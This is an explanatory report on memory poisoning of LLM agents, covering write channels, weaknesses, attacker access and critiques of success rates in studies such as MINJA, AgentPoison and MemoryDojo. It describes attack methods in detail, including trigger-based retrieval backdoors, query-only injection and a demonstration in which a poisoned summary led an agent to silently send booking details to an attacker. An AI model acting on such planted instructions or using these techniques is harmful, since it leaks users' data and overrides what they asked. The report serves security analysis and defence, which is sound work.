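# Memory poisoning of LLM agents: how it is tested, and why locally correct experiences fail on new tasks

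## How agents store and reuse experience

Memory poisoning means planting content in the records an AI agent keeps between tasks in order to mislead the agent later. An agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that plans and uses tools to take actions such as sending email, editing files, running code or browsing the web. Many agents keep notes on past work and on what their users want, and use those notes in new tasks. The notes make agents more useful, but they also let outsiders who can influence an agent, such as a stranger who sends it an email, affect its work weeks later.

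### Why an agent needs memory

Using a language model does not change its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Any other information the model uses must fit in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes before producing its next output. The window holds the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results. That text is gone when the session ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, begins each session with a fresh window, according to the company's documentation.

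Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that works on the same code for weeks. Without memory, it has to relearn the code's layout every Monday and may retry the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. A larger context window does not fully solve this problem. Du cites MemoryArena, a test whose tasks depend on earlier sessions, where an agent with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks and one with only a long context window completed roughly 45%.

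Persistent memory is information that an agent keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) distinguishes memory stored as text from memory stored in a model's parameters or internal numerical states. Text matters most here, partly because it is common and partly because people can read and correct it.

### Facts, experiences and skills

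*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides the contents of long-term memory into facts, experiences and skills. An agent that handles returns for an online shop, an example adapted from Du, might store the fact that a certain customer writes dates with the day first. An experience is a record of a past task, what the agent did and how it turned out. For example, a customer reported that a cheap mug had arrived cracked, the agent sent a new one without waiting for the old one to come back, and the customer was happy. A skill is a stored procedure that the agent loads and follows when a task seems to match. For returns, the procedure might be to find the order, check the delivery date, ask for a photograph, issue a label and confirm by email.

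Terms vary from paper to paper. Hu and colleagues count skills as one type of experience and order the types by how far they are from the original events. In their terms, a "case" records a situation and its solution, a "strategy" records a general lesson, and a "skill" is something the agent can execute. Skills come as scripts, executable routines or whole directories of files (*Demystifying Agent Skills*, 2026).

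Abstracting a record from the original events makes it shorter and easier to reuse. But according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026), a procedure omits the evidence that justified it. A reader can see from the mug case that the item was cheap, but can't tell from a returns procedure which cases it came from, or whether there was more than one. Dash and colleagues regard skills as the higher-impact target for an attacker because a skill, once loaded, directs what the agent does, while a fact only informs it.

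### One cycle, from a cracked mug to the next customer

As the agent works, its context window fills with the customer's message, the order record, the photograph and the replies. The agent then turns this raw history into summaries, rules or skills, a step called consolidation. Researchers also call it reflection when the agent draws lessons. Typically, a model receives the transcript and an instruction to extract whatever might be useful later. It might produce the sentence "For damaged items, send a replacement at once without waiting for the return," which the system stores as an entry.

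Weeks later, a different customer writes that a vase has arrived in pieces. The system searches the store, finds the entry and places it in the context window beside the new message. The model uses both texts to choose its next action, and sends a new vase. The system writes to the store at the end of this session too, so the store may now hold a second success for the same rule.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, put the cycle into two lines. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the user's request in that session, and $\tau_t$ the full record of what happened in it. Then

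$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is retrieval, the selection of stored entries for the current task, and $c_t$ is the text it returns. $U$ stands for all the operations in a memory write (extracting, merging, rewriting and linking). The two lines form a loop because $c_t$ affects the agent's actions, which become part of $\tau_t$, and $\tau_t$ is then used to update memory. One bad write can therefore affect many later steps, as Du points out.

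Consolidation can improve a record or damage it. In one of Du's examples, a user corrects the date format on three separate days, and the system usefully condenses the corrections into a single preference. In another, a user tells an agent on the first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction is still in the summary after one round of summarising but is missing by the third. The shop's rule also omits the fact that the mug was cheap, so it covers damaged items of any price.

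Some systems push agents to keep their notes short. HERMES, an agent built by Nous Research, limits its main notes file to 2,200 characters. If a new entry would exceed the limit, the write fails until the agent shortens or removes something, according to the developer's *Persistent Memory*.

### Retrieval by similarity and automatic loading

A store of any size holds more than will fit in the window, so the system has to choose. The usual method relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text, and a separate model produces these lists in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system computes one list for every entry when it stores it, and another for each new request. It then returns the entries whose lists lie nearest to that of the request. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two lists $q$ and $e$:

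$$\text{sim}(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the message about the vase has the embedding (4, 3), the rule about damaged items has (3, 4), and the note about date formats has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The rule scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the note scores (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28, so the rule goes to the model. The message and the rule can match without sharing a word. OpenClaw, another widely used agent, cuts its notes into small pieces and searches them by embeddings, keywords or both, as OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes.

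That formula doesn't account for whether an entry is true, who wrote it, or whether its advice suits the current case. A message about an expensive laptop with a broken hinge would probably match the same rule, although the shop may want the laptop back before it sends another. Du notes more generally that the most similar record is often not the most useful one. For example, a user who asks why something crashed needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may look nothing like the question.

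An agent can instead skip the choice and load certain text at the start of every session. Claude Code does this with its instruction files and with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index, whichever limit comes first. It keeps more detailed notes in separate files and opens them when needed. HERMES places a snapshot of its two notes files in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The snapshot doesn't change during a session, so a new entry has no effect through the system prompt until the next session. Past conversations remain searchable, and skills load only when they seem relevant.

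*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between files in a programmer's workspace. Some enter the context for every task, while others enter only if the agent follows an instruction to read them. Anyone evaluating an agent needs to know how an entry gets loaded, because a bad entry in an automatically loaded file is present for every request, even unrelated ones, while one in a searchable store can go unnoticed for months until someone raises its topic.

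Published descriptions of these systems sometimes disagree. Dash and colleagues wrote that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls the search tool, but OpenClaw's documentation describes a long-term memory file that loads at the start of a session. The accounts may concern different versions or different files, so readers may want to check the installation they are using.

### How poisoning differs from prompt injection

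Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it in the current session. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store content that misleads it in later sessions. According to Dash and colleagues, an attacker using prompt injection must get the text into the context window each time it is to have an effect, while an attacker poisoning memory needs only one successful write.

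Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to all later invoices, long after the email has left the context. Gadgil and colleagues compare the two kinds of attack to reflected and stored cross-site scripting on websites. In the reflected form, hostile code travels inside a request and runs only when a victim makes that request, while in the stored form it sits on the site's server and runs for everyone who loads the page.

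Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap, since an injected instruction can cause the memory write, but text that works for one may not work for the other. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested injection text from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that use tools, on agents with long-term memory. The text failed almost every time on all but two of them. It took effect in 1–22% of trials on MemoryOS and in 92% on ExpeL, which keeps records of whole past runs. The paper attributes the failures to the text rarely being retrieved and to wording that was not designed to act in a later conversation. Doing well on a prompt injection test is therefore weak evidence that an agent resists memory poisoning.

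### The four steps to harm

For a stored entry to do harm, four things have to happen. The agent writes the content to memory. A later session retrieves it, by search or by automatic loading. The model acts on it. And the action is wrong for the task. Each has its own probability, given that the earlier ones have occurred, and the overall chance is the product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{acted on} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{acted on}).$$

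The table follows 1,000 attempts to plant an entry, with one later request after each attempt. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Attempts remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Written to memory | 50% | 500 |
| Retrieved for the later request | 40% | 200 |
| Acted on | 50% | 100 |
| Wrong for the task | 80% | 80 |

Each step happens at least 40% of the time, but only 8% of attempts end in harm. If the entry goes into a file that loads automatically, retrieval rises to 100% and harm to 20%. After a successful write, each later request in the table has a 16% chance of ending in harm (40% × 50% × 80%). Over ten such requests, the chance of at least one harmful action is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 82%. Multiplying by the 50% chance of the write gives roughly 41% per attempt. This calculation assumes that the requests are independent, but real ones rarely are,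 because if a search misses an entry once, searches for similar requests will probably miss it too.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites two success rates for InjecMEM, an attack that its developers tested on MemoryOS. When the system retrieved the planted entry, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time. Retrieval and success occurred together in 35.6% of cases. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests that the system retrieved the entry in about 46% of cases. Treating 76.6% as the overall risk would overstate it by about a factor of two.

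Studies of attacks rarely report the chance that an action is wrong for the task. That figure is unnecessary because the tester picks a harmful goal, such as copying invoices to a stranger, so acting on the entry always does harm. Acting on an accurate entry can help or do harm. The rule about damaged items was right for the mug and the vase but would be a costly mistake for the laptop, even though nobody attacked the shop. In such a case, writing, retrieval and action all work as the memory's designers intended, and the risk depends on whether the old lesson fits the new task.

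## Who can write to an agent's memory, and what counts as success

Planted content can't do harm until it is in memory, so an assessor first needs to know how the agent writes to memory and who can influence those writes, and then how much access a real attacker would have. Published success rates are useful only after that, because each rate depends on the access the study gave its attacker and what it counted as a success.

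### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues list four write channels, the routes by which an agent puts content into persistent memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and who or what decides the content.

| Write channel | What starts the write | Who or what decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to store something | The author of the request |
| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any content the agent meets during a task | The model, judging whether the content fits the policy |
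| Compaction of long history | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model that writes the summary |
| Turning a finished task into a skill | The way the task went, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user | The agent, judging that the steps are worth reusing |

In the online shop, a customer might explicitly ask the agent to remember a new delivery address. If the system prompt tells the agent to save useful information about suppliers, the agent could save a line about new packaging from a supplier's brochure, although nobody asked it to save that line. A long dispute over a refund could fill the context window and cause the system to compact the conversation into a summary. After working out how to file a claim on a courier's unfamiliar website, the agent might save the steps as a skill.

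The channel depends on what triggers the write, regardless of the stored content. For example, a user who asks the agent to turn a finished task into a skill is using the explicit instruction channel. Dash and colleagues call writes through this channel direct writes, because the agent copies the content from the request. They call writes through the other three channels inferred writes, because the model works out what to store. Inferred writes are harder to audit, since the transcript may not contain an instruction to write to memory.

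Not every agent has all four channels. In Dash and colleagues' tests, HERMES could turn finished tasks into skills and OpenClaw could not. An assessor can usually tell which channels an agent has by reading the system prompt for a storage policy, finding out when the system compacts its history, and checking whether the agent can create or edit skills. The four channels cover only the writes the agent makes itself. A person or program with permission to edit the memory files or the database bypasses all four, so the assessor needs to list them separately.

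### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues also name nine weaknesses that let outsiders exploit these channels: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding system.

A language model receives everything in its context window as one sequence, with no structural boundary between instructions and data, so it may follow an instruction in an email as if the user had typed it. This lets strangers use the explicit instruction channel. The model also can't reliably tell which source a piece of text came from when the window contains several. It may therefore give a supplier's claim the same weight as the user's own statement when it applies a storage policy or writes a summary.

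The prompt weaknesses are gaps in the written instructions. A storage policy may be too vague. In the OpenClaw version that Dash and colleagues examined, for example, the policy left the model to judge what was relevant or important enough to save. Compaction prompts typically don't require the model to keep trusted and untrusted material separate.

The remaining five weaknesses lie in the software around the model:

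- Nothing checks an entry between the model's decision to store it and the write itself.
- User messages, web pages, tool results and old memories all share one context window.
- Outside content counts towards the limit that sets off compaction, so an outsider can influence when compaction happens.
- The agent saves new skills without inspection or approval.
- An agent that refines its own skills can entrench a bad one, because it treats any step that ran without an error as validated and builds later versions around it.

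The count of nine is somewhat arbitrary because, as Dash and colleagues describe it, unchecked skill creation has the same structure as unchecked memory writes, with a more dangerous target. Their tests also don't switch off one weakness at a time, so the results can't show which fix would help most. The grouping is still useful because it shows who can act. The agent's operator can often rewrite a prompt the same day, but adding a check before each write requires changing the software. If the model fails to separate instructions from data, the operator can do little except choose another model or limit what it reads.

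### What the attacker can reach

The attacker with the least access can only put text where the agent will read it. MPBench, a test that Dash and colleagues built, assumes this kind of attacker. This attacker can write a web page, document or email that the agent will process, but can't read or edit memory, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

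In MemoryDojo, a test by Yang and colleagues, the attacker adds text to one tool result and does nothing else. In part of the test, another model improves this text using a description of the memory system and feedback from practice runs. An outsider could arrange this for an open-source memory system but would find it much harder for a private one. All five memory systems in MemoryDojo are open source.

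AgentPoison, an attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), is at the other extreme. The attacker can add records to part of the agent's database and knows which embedding model the agent uses for retrieval. The agent retrieves the planted records when a later request contains a trigger, a phrase chosen for that purpose. Chen and colleagues defend the assumption of database access by pointing to agents that use an outside retrieval service or an unverified source such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. The assumption is plausible for a knowledge base, but the public usually cannot edit an agent's own notes on past tasks.

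The ordinary user falls between these two, and can talk to the agent but has no special permissions. In the online shop, the ordinary users are customers, and if the agent keeps one memory for everybody, one customer's session can affect the next customer's. A personal assistant's only ordinary user is its owner. An assessor therefore needs to know whether users share a memory before deciding whether attacks by ordinary users matter.

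### An attack by an ordinary user: MINJA

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could poison an agent's memory just by asking it questions. They call the attack MINJA. Each agent in the study has one memory shared by all users. The agent stores past queries with the reasoning that followed, and retrieves the most similar records as examples for new queries.

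The attacker picks a victim term, such as a patient's ID, and asks questions about it. Each question includes added text that leads the agent to reason as if the question concerned a different patient. The agent itself then saves the question and the misleading reasoning to memory. Over successive queries, the attacker removes the added text so that the stored questions look more like a real user's. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these records, copy their reasoning and return the wrong patient's data.

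Dong and colleagues tried this on an agent that searches hospital records, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each victim term, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 queries from other users, then asked 10 or 30 new questions containing the term. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries led the agent to produce the intended false reasoning, and 76.8% of the victims' questions later received that reasoning in reply. The second rate ranged from 57% for patient IDs to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

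The set-up favoured the attacker in two ways. The attacker sent roughly a quarter of all queries, and no other user's query mentioned the victim term. The agent therefore had no legitimate records about the same patient or product to retrieve instead of the planted ones. A busy hospital's agent would probably have many such records.

Dong and colleagues varied the number of unrelated queries. In the patient ID test, the attack's success rate fell from 69% with 25 such queries to 31% with 100. In the medication and shopping tests, it stayed above 80% throughout. They suggest the rate fell in the patient ID test because questions about different patients are short and look alike, which makes the planted records harder to retrieve among the rest.

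User feedback offered little protection. The shopping agent stored only tasks that the user judged correct, and in the attacker's sessions that user was the attacker. Screening queries with GPT-4o had uneven results. When given instructions written for the hospital agent, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack queries in the patient ID test but none of the 135 in shopping. With more general instructions, it caught 53 of the shopping queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in the patient ID test.

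Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack as Dong and colleagues tested it. They reply that an attacker could still disguise their identity, for instance by hijacking an account. That is true, but doing so requires much more than the ability to ask questions, and someone who controls a victim's account can do plenty of harm without MINJA.

*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the attacker is an ordinary user and that the memory is shared. Unlike MINJA's false records, the solutions this attacker submits are correct for the problems they come with. The damage comes from the general rule the agent draws from them.

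### What each success rate counts

All five studies report an attack success rate, or ASR, but they count different things.

| Study | What the attacker can do | What the ASR counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, AgentPoison | Add records to part of the database, with knowledge of the embedding model; a later request must contain the trigger | Three separate rates: requests for which every retrieved record is a planted one; target actions, given that retrieval; and final effects, such as a collision |
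| Dong and colleagues, MINJA | Ask questions as an ordinary user of a shared memory | Victims' questions that get the planted reasoning in reply |
| Dash and colleagues, MPBench | Write outside content that the agent reads | Test cases in which the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in memory after the session |
| Yang and colleagues, MemoryDojo | Add text to one tool result, once | Attacks that succeed in the same session in which the agent reads the planted text |
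| Wang and colleagues, OEP | Submit worked cases as an ordinary user of a shared memory | A rate reported beside the accuracy lost on later tasks, or beside the extra steps in tool use |

A single attack would get very different scores under these definitions. In the table of 1,000 attempts, the invented odds are 50% that the entry is written, 40% that a written entry is retrieved, 50% that the agent acts on a retrieved entry, and 80% that this action is wrong. The ASR is then 50% under MPBench's definition and 10% under MINJA's, which requires the agent to write the entry, retrieve it and act on it. In AgentPoison, the attacker places the record in the database directly, so the write is certain, and the same odds give 40% for retrieval, 50% for action once the record is retrieved, and 16% for the final effect.

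MemoryDojo's ASR can't be calculated from these odds because it covers only the session in which the agent first reads the planted text, before memory has played any part. Yang and colleagues measure later effects separately, and the two can move in opposite directions. With one memory system, A-MEM, optimising the planted text lowered the ASR from 25% to 19% but raised the share of runs with at least one later success from 46% to 71%.

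MPBench also has a second rate, which allows a fairer comparison with MINJA. Let $N$ be the number of test cases, $N'$ the number in which the planted instruction reached memory, and $K$ the number of those in which it also influenced the agent in a later session. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N'}{N}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{K}{N'}, \qquad \text{ASR} \times \text{RSR} = \frac{K}{N}.$$

RSR stands for retrieval success rate, although it counts changes in the agent's behaviour. The product is the share of all test cases in which the planted instruction entered memory and later changed the agent's behaviour. With the made-up odds, RSR is 20% and the product is 10%, the same as the MINJA figure.

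Other abbreviations are just as easy to misread. In MemoryDojo, RSR is the share of later sessions in which the agent retrieved planted content, whether or not it acted on it. Both MINJA and MemoryDojo report an ISR, which measures success at getting content into memory. MINJA counts the attack queries for which the agent produced the intended reasoning, while MemoryDojo checks the memory itself and accepts even a fragment of the planted text.

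Abstracts can also leave it unclear which kind of success a rate measures. Chen and colleagues' abstract gives AgentPoison an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches their figure for retrieval (82%), but their rate for the final effect is 63%.

Even if the papers defined success the same way, their figures would come from very different experiments. AgentPoison's main tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. MPBench used GPT-OSS-120B, and MemoryDojo mainly used GPT-5.6 Luna. The memories ranged from empty stores to a database of 23,000 driving experiences. An attack that requires database access and has a modest success rate may also matter less to an operator than one that succeeds half as often but requires only an email.

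Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They reran AgentPoison and MINJA on the same school mathematics questions, with the same model, type of memory and number of interactions. MINJA's ASR was 69% and AgentPoison's was 46%. The averages in the opening pages of the original papers rank them the other way, with 76.8% for MINJA and over 80% for AgentPoison. The rerun establishes the order only for that set-up, which Wang and colleagues designed to evaluate their own attack.

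### Abuse and demonstrations in real products

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying memory poisoning as a form of advertising, and named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. This is evidence of use in practice, which success rates from experiments don't provide. A website offers a button for summarising the page with AI. The link behind it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or favour it in future.

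Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind. The prompts came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and legal services. These were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the trend to publicly available tools that add such buttons to a website.

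These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text or how many later recommendations changed. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. There is good evidence that companies are trying to plant memories, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

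The buttons also use a kind of access that none of the five studies tests. A single click sends the company's text to the assistant as the user's own prompt. MPBench and MemoryDojo rule out attackers who can alter or send the user's messages, and the attackers in MINJA and OEP submit their material through their own sessions. A defence that treats the user's messages as trusted and web pages as untrusted could miss this attack, so an assessor should list pre-filled links as a separate route.

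TrapDoor, a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through malicious software packages, may be a second case of abuse. The security company Socket reported in May 2026 that the campaign had hit 34 packages. Yang and colleagues cite that report as threat intelligence on how memory can give a brief exposure lasting effects. Their citation alone is weak evidence of memory poisoning because they don't describe what TrapDoor did to any agent's memory.

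The other documented cases are demonstrations by researchers. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, an October 2025 article by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes one on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. In their scenario, an attacker persuades a user to give the assistant a link to a page with hidden instructions. The assistant's reply looks normal, but when the session ends, the model that summarises it for memory includes the hidden instructions in the summary.

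Several days later the user returned to book another trip. Bedrock placed the stored summary among the agent's system instructions, and the agent made the booking while silently sending the details to the attacker's server. In terms of the four channels, this was a compaction write followed by automatic loading. Unit 42 used Amazon's default summary prompt, which included the line "NEVER forget any detail from the input conversation" and didn't separate trusted from untrusted material.

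Each user of the travel assistant had a separate memory. This would have stopped MINJA but not this attack, because the victim's own agent read the page. The team had left Bedrock's Guardrails feature off. Amazon's representatives told Unit 42 that turning it on with the policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections can mitigate this specific attack, and describes the underlying problem as prompt injection rather than a vulnerability in Bedrock. The article describes one example and gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible on a minimally protected agent but not how often it would work.

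Dash and colleagues list this case among "real-world incidents", which is misleading because the attacker, the victim and the chatbot were all part of Unit 42's test. The same list links Microsoft's findings to its Azure cloud service, although Microsoft observed attempts across several companies' assistants.

Cloud permissions are another possible route to an agent's memory. Unit 42 has also examined Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, where agents keep long-term and short-term memory in dedicated resources. A setup toolkit can create an agent's permissions automatically, which Unit 42 considers a significant security risk. If one agent's permissions let it write to another's memory, an attacker who takes over the first agent has the kind of database access that AgentPoison assumes.

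A more recent attack, MEMGHOST, plants false data in OpenClaw's memory by email. Antipov (2026) reported on it in July in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email and the AI assistant is already lying to you"). Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false data in 49% of cases. Like the ASR in MPBench, this figure measures successful writes, and the agent could later act on the false data in far fewer cases.

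## Testing whether planted records are retrieved: AgentPoison

Chen and colleagues published AgentPoison in July 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They planted records directly in the agent's database, then tested whether the agent retrieved the records, acted on them and caused the intended harm. Most other recent attacks, including MEMGHOST, start by getting an agent to write something to memory. AgentPoison has since become a standard comparison for newer attacks and defences, and some of those studies also reuse its measures.

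### How a trigger steers retrieval

AgentPoison exploits similarity search. The attacker includes the trigger phrase in every planted record. A request that contains the phrase gets an embedding far from those of ordinary requests and close only to the planted records, so the system retrieves them. Requests without the phrase keep their usual embeddings, so the system retrieves the usual records for them.

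The online shop can show the arithmetic if each embedding gets a third number. The message about the broken vase becomes (4, 3, 0) and the rule about damaged items becomes (3, 4, 0). Suppose that a trigger changes the third number to 12 in any text that contains it. The message with the trigger is then (4, 3, 12), and a planted record with the trigger might be (3, 4, 12). The cosine similarities are:

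| | Rule about damaged items | Planted record |
|---|---|---|
| Message without the trigger | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Message with the trigger | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Real triggers are less neat than this single-number example, but they follow the same pattern. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. A few planted records can be enough to create one, because few other records are in their region. Testing the agent on ordinary requests is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since those requests don't contain the trigger.

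### Three agents and a few planted records

Chen and colleagues attacked three existing research agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's path and had 23,000 stored driving experiences. A question-answering agent built with the ReAct method searched 10,000 Wikipedia passages to answer yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA test set. EHRAgent answers questions about health records by writing code. Its memory originally held four experiences, and Chen and colleagues added 700 because almost every attack they tried had a high success rate against such a small memory. A newly installed agent with a nearly empty memory may be an easy target for the same reason.

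Each agent ran with two language models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3, and two kinds of retriever, for twelve combinations in all. The retriever computes embeddings and finds the nearest records. Developers train a contrastive retriever separately, on examples of texts that do and don't belong together, and an end-to-end retriever jointly with the language model that uses its results. In each combination, Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four other ways of choosing a trigger.

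AgentPoison planted 20 records in the driving agent's memory, 4 in the question-answering agent's and 2 in the health agent's. The abstract gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which is right for driving (0.09%) and question answering (0.04%), but the health agent's rate is closer to 0.3%, since its memory held roughly 700 records.

In the question-answering and health-record tasks, the planted records contained altered outputs. For the driving task, Chen and colleagues took real experiences in which stopping was right and only added the trigger, so each driving record was correct for its own situation. The harm came from the agent associating the trigger with stopping and then stopping where it shouldn't.

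### Four measures and their averages

Chen and colleagues measure three success rates. The first is how often the agent retrieves only planted records. The second is how often, after such a retrieval, it produces the target action, such as a plan to stop suddenly. The third is the share of all requests with the trigger in which the attack has its end-to-end effect. They also measure normal accuracy, which is the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly while the planted records are in its database.

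The intended outcome differs between agents. For question answering, it is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and for health records, it is a command that deletes data. For driving, Chen and colleagues mention collisions as an example, but what they measured was how far the planned path strays from a reference path over the next three seconds. With $\hat\zeta$ for the planned path, $\zeta$ for the reference path and $T$ for the three seconds, the attack succeeds if

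$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t}^{t+T} \lVert \hat\zeta(s) - \zeta(s) \rVert^2 \, ds > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest deviation they regard as safe.

Over the twelve combinations, AgentPoison averaged 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the target action and 62.6% for the end-to-end effect. Normal accuracy fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points, a figure that can be reproduced from the individual results only by counting every rise in accuracy as zero. With the rises included, the net loss is about 0.03 points. On either calculation, the planted records did little damage to ordinary requests.

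Retrieval averaged 98% for the health records agent, 81% for the driving agent and 64% for the question-answering agent. The abstract's "> 80%" for "each agent" is therefore wrong for question answering, even as a retrieval figure.

The end-to-end figure is harder to interpret because it is higher than the share of requests for which both of the steps that should lead to it succeeded. That share, the retrieval rate multiplied by the target action rate, averages about 49% over the twelve combinations. Part of the gap could come from requests that retrieved a mixture of planted and genuine records, which the retrieval measure doesn't count. Some could also come from mistakes that agents make without being attacked.

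The next table averages the two retrievers. The last column is 100% minus the agent's accuracy with no attack.

| Agent and model | Retrieval | Target action | End-to-end effect | Wrong without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, GPT-3.5 | 82% | 67% | 58% | 8% |
| Driving, Llama 3 | 80% | 94% | 57% | 17% |
| Question answering, GPT-3.5 | 65% | 64% | 65% | 37% |
| Question answering, Llama 3 | 63% | 22% | 72% | 51% |
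| Health records, GPT-3.5 | 98% | 95% | 56% | 28% |
| Health records, Llama 3 | 98% | 15% | 67% | 65% |

On the question-answering and health-record tasks, Llama 3 took the target action much less often than GPT-3.5 but had a higher end-to-end attack success rate. It also made many more mistakes than GPT-3.5 when there was no attack.

### Ordinary mistakes may count as successes

BadChain, one of the four comparison methods, shows the problem most clearly. Its triggers aren't optimised for retrieval. On question answering with Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, its retrieval rate was 1.2%, or about 3 of the 229 questions, and the agent took the target action on none of those 3. Its end-to-end success rate was still 45.1%.

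Without any attack, the same agent answered 49% of the questions incorrectly, about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. A wrong answer is the attack's intended outcome, so ordinary errors could account for all of BadChain's 45.1%. The result doesn't require another explanation, although the agent may have retrieved one or two planted passages among genuine ones for some questions, and a strange phrase in a question might confuse it by itself.

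The results for the health agent with Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever raise the same doubt about AgentPoison itself. Retrieval succeeded for 96.7% of requests, and the agent took the target action in 7.7% of those, or 7.4% of all requests. Even if it also took the target action in the remaining 3.3%, the total would be under 11%. The reported end-to-end success rate is 68.9%, so at least 58% of requests were counted as successes without the target action. The unattacked agent was wrong 67.2% of the time, which is close enough to 68.9% to suggest that ordinary wrong answers may have been counted as successes. By the paper's own definition, a success here should require a command to delete data.

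With Llama 3 and the contrastive retriever, BadChain and AgentPoison had the same end-to-end rate on the health agent, 65.6%, although retrieval rates were 31.1% for BadChain and 100% for AgentPoison. If planted records caused most of the successes, the end-to-end rates should have differed too.

The end-to-end measure can't just be the error rate, though. AutoDAN, another comparison method, scored 22.7% on the same question-answering set-up where BadChain scored 45.1%. If the measure counted every wrong answer, AutoDAN's trigger would have cut the agent's errors from 49% to 23%, which is hard to believe. The published definitions don't explain this result, and it isn't clear how consistently the scoring treated ordinary mistakes.

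A control would have settled much of this. Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the unattacked agents but not their rate on the end-to-end measure. The effect of the planted records is the difference between two runs with the same requests:

$$\Delta = P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{trigger, planted records}) - P(\text{bad outcome} \mid \text{trigger, clean memory}).$$

The requests must contain the trigger both times, so that any confusion the trigger itself causes cancels out. The published numbers allow only a rough estimate of $\Delta$. On question answering, AgentPoison's end-to-end rate averaged 68.5%, while the unattacked agents were wrong 43.8% of the time. If every wrong answer counts as a success, the attack added about 25 percentage points.

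The driving results look more reliable. The unattacked driving agents were wrong only 7–17% of the time, and the retrieval rate multiplied by the target-action rate (55–77%) is similar to or higher than the end-to-end rate (55–60%). The health agent with GPT-3.5 also clearly followed the planted records. It reasoned that it should delete a patient's data in more than 90% of requests, although only 56% ended in the intended outcome. AgentPoison therefore caused harmful behaviour in some agents, but 62.6% is a poor estimate of how often this happened.

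### Other embedding models and altered triggers

To design a trigger, the attacker needs to know how the agent's embedding model maps texts to vectors. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters. They call this a limitation but argue that triggers transfer between embedding models, so an attacker could design the trigger on a public model and use it against an agent whose model is private.

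Chen and colleagues tested whether a trigger designed on one embedding model works on others. They used five open models: DPR, ANCE and BGE, which are trained contrastively, and REALM and ORQA, which are trained end-to-end. They designed a trigger on each and tried it on the other four, as well as on an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through a paid interface. The triggers generally transferred well, and best between models trained in the same way. They suggest that models trained on similar data leave similar regions of the embedding space empty, so a phrase that is unusual for one model is probably unusual for another. Keeping the embedding model secret is therefore weak protection, at least against this attack.

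Some changes to the trigger's wording lowered retrieval much more than others. On the driving agent with GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever, inserting three random letters lowered retrieval from 80% to 47%. Rephrasing the trigger while keeping its meaning lowered it to 66%, and inserting a whole word lowered it only to 78%.

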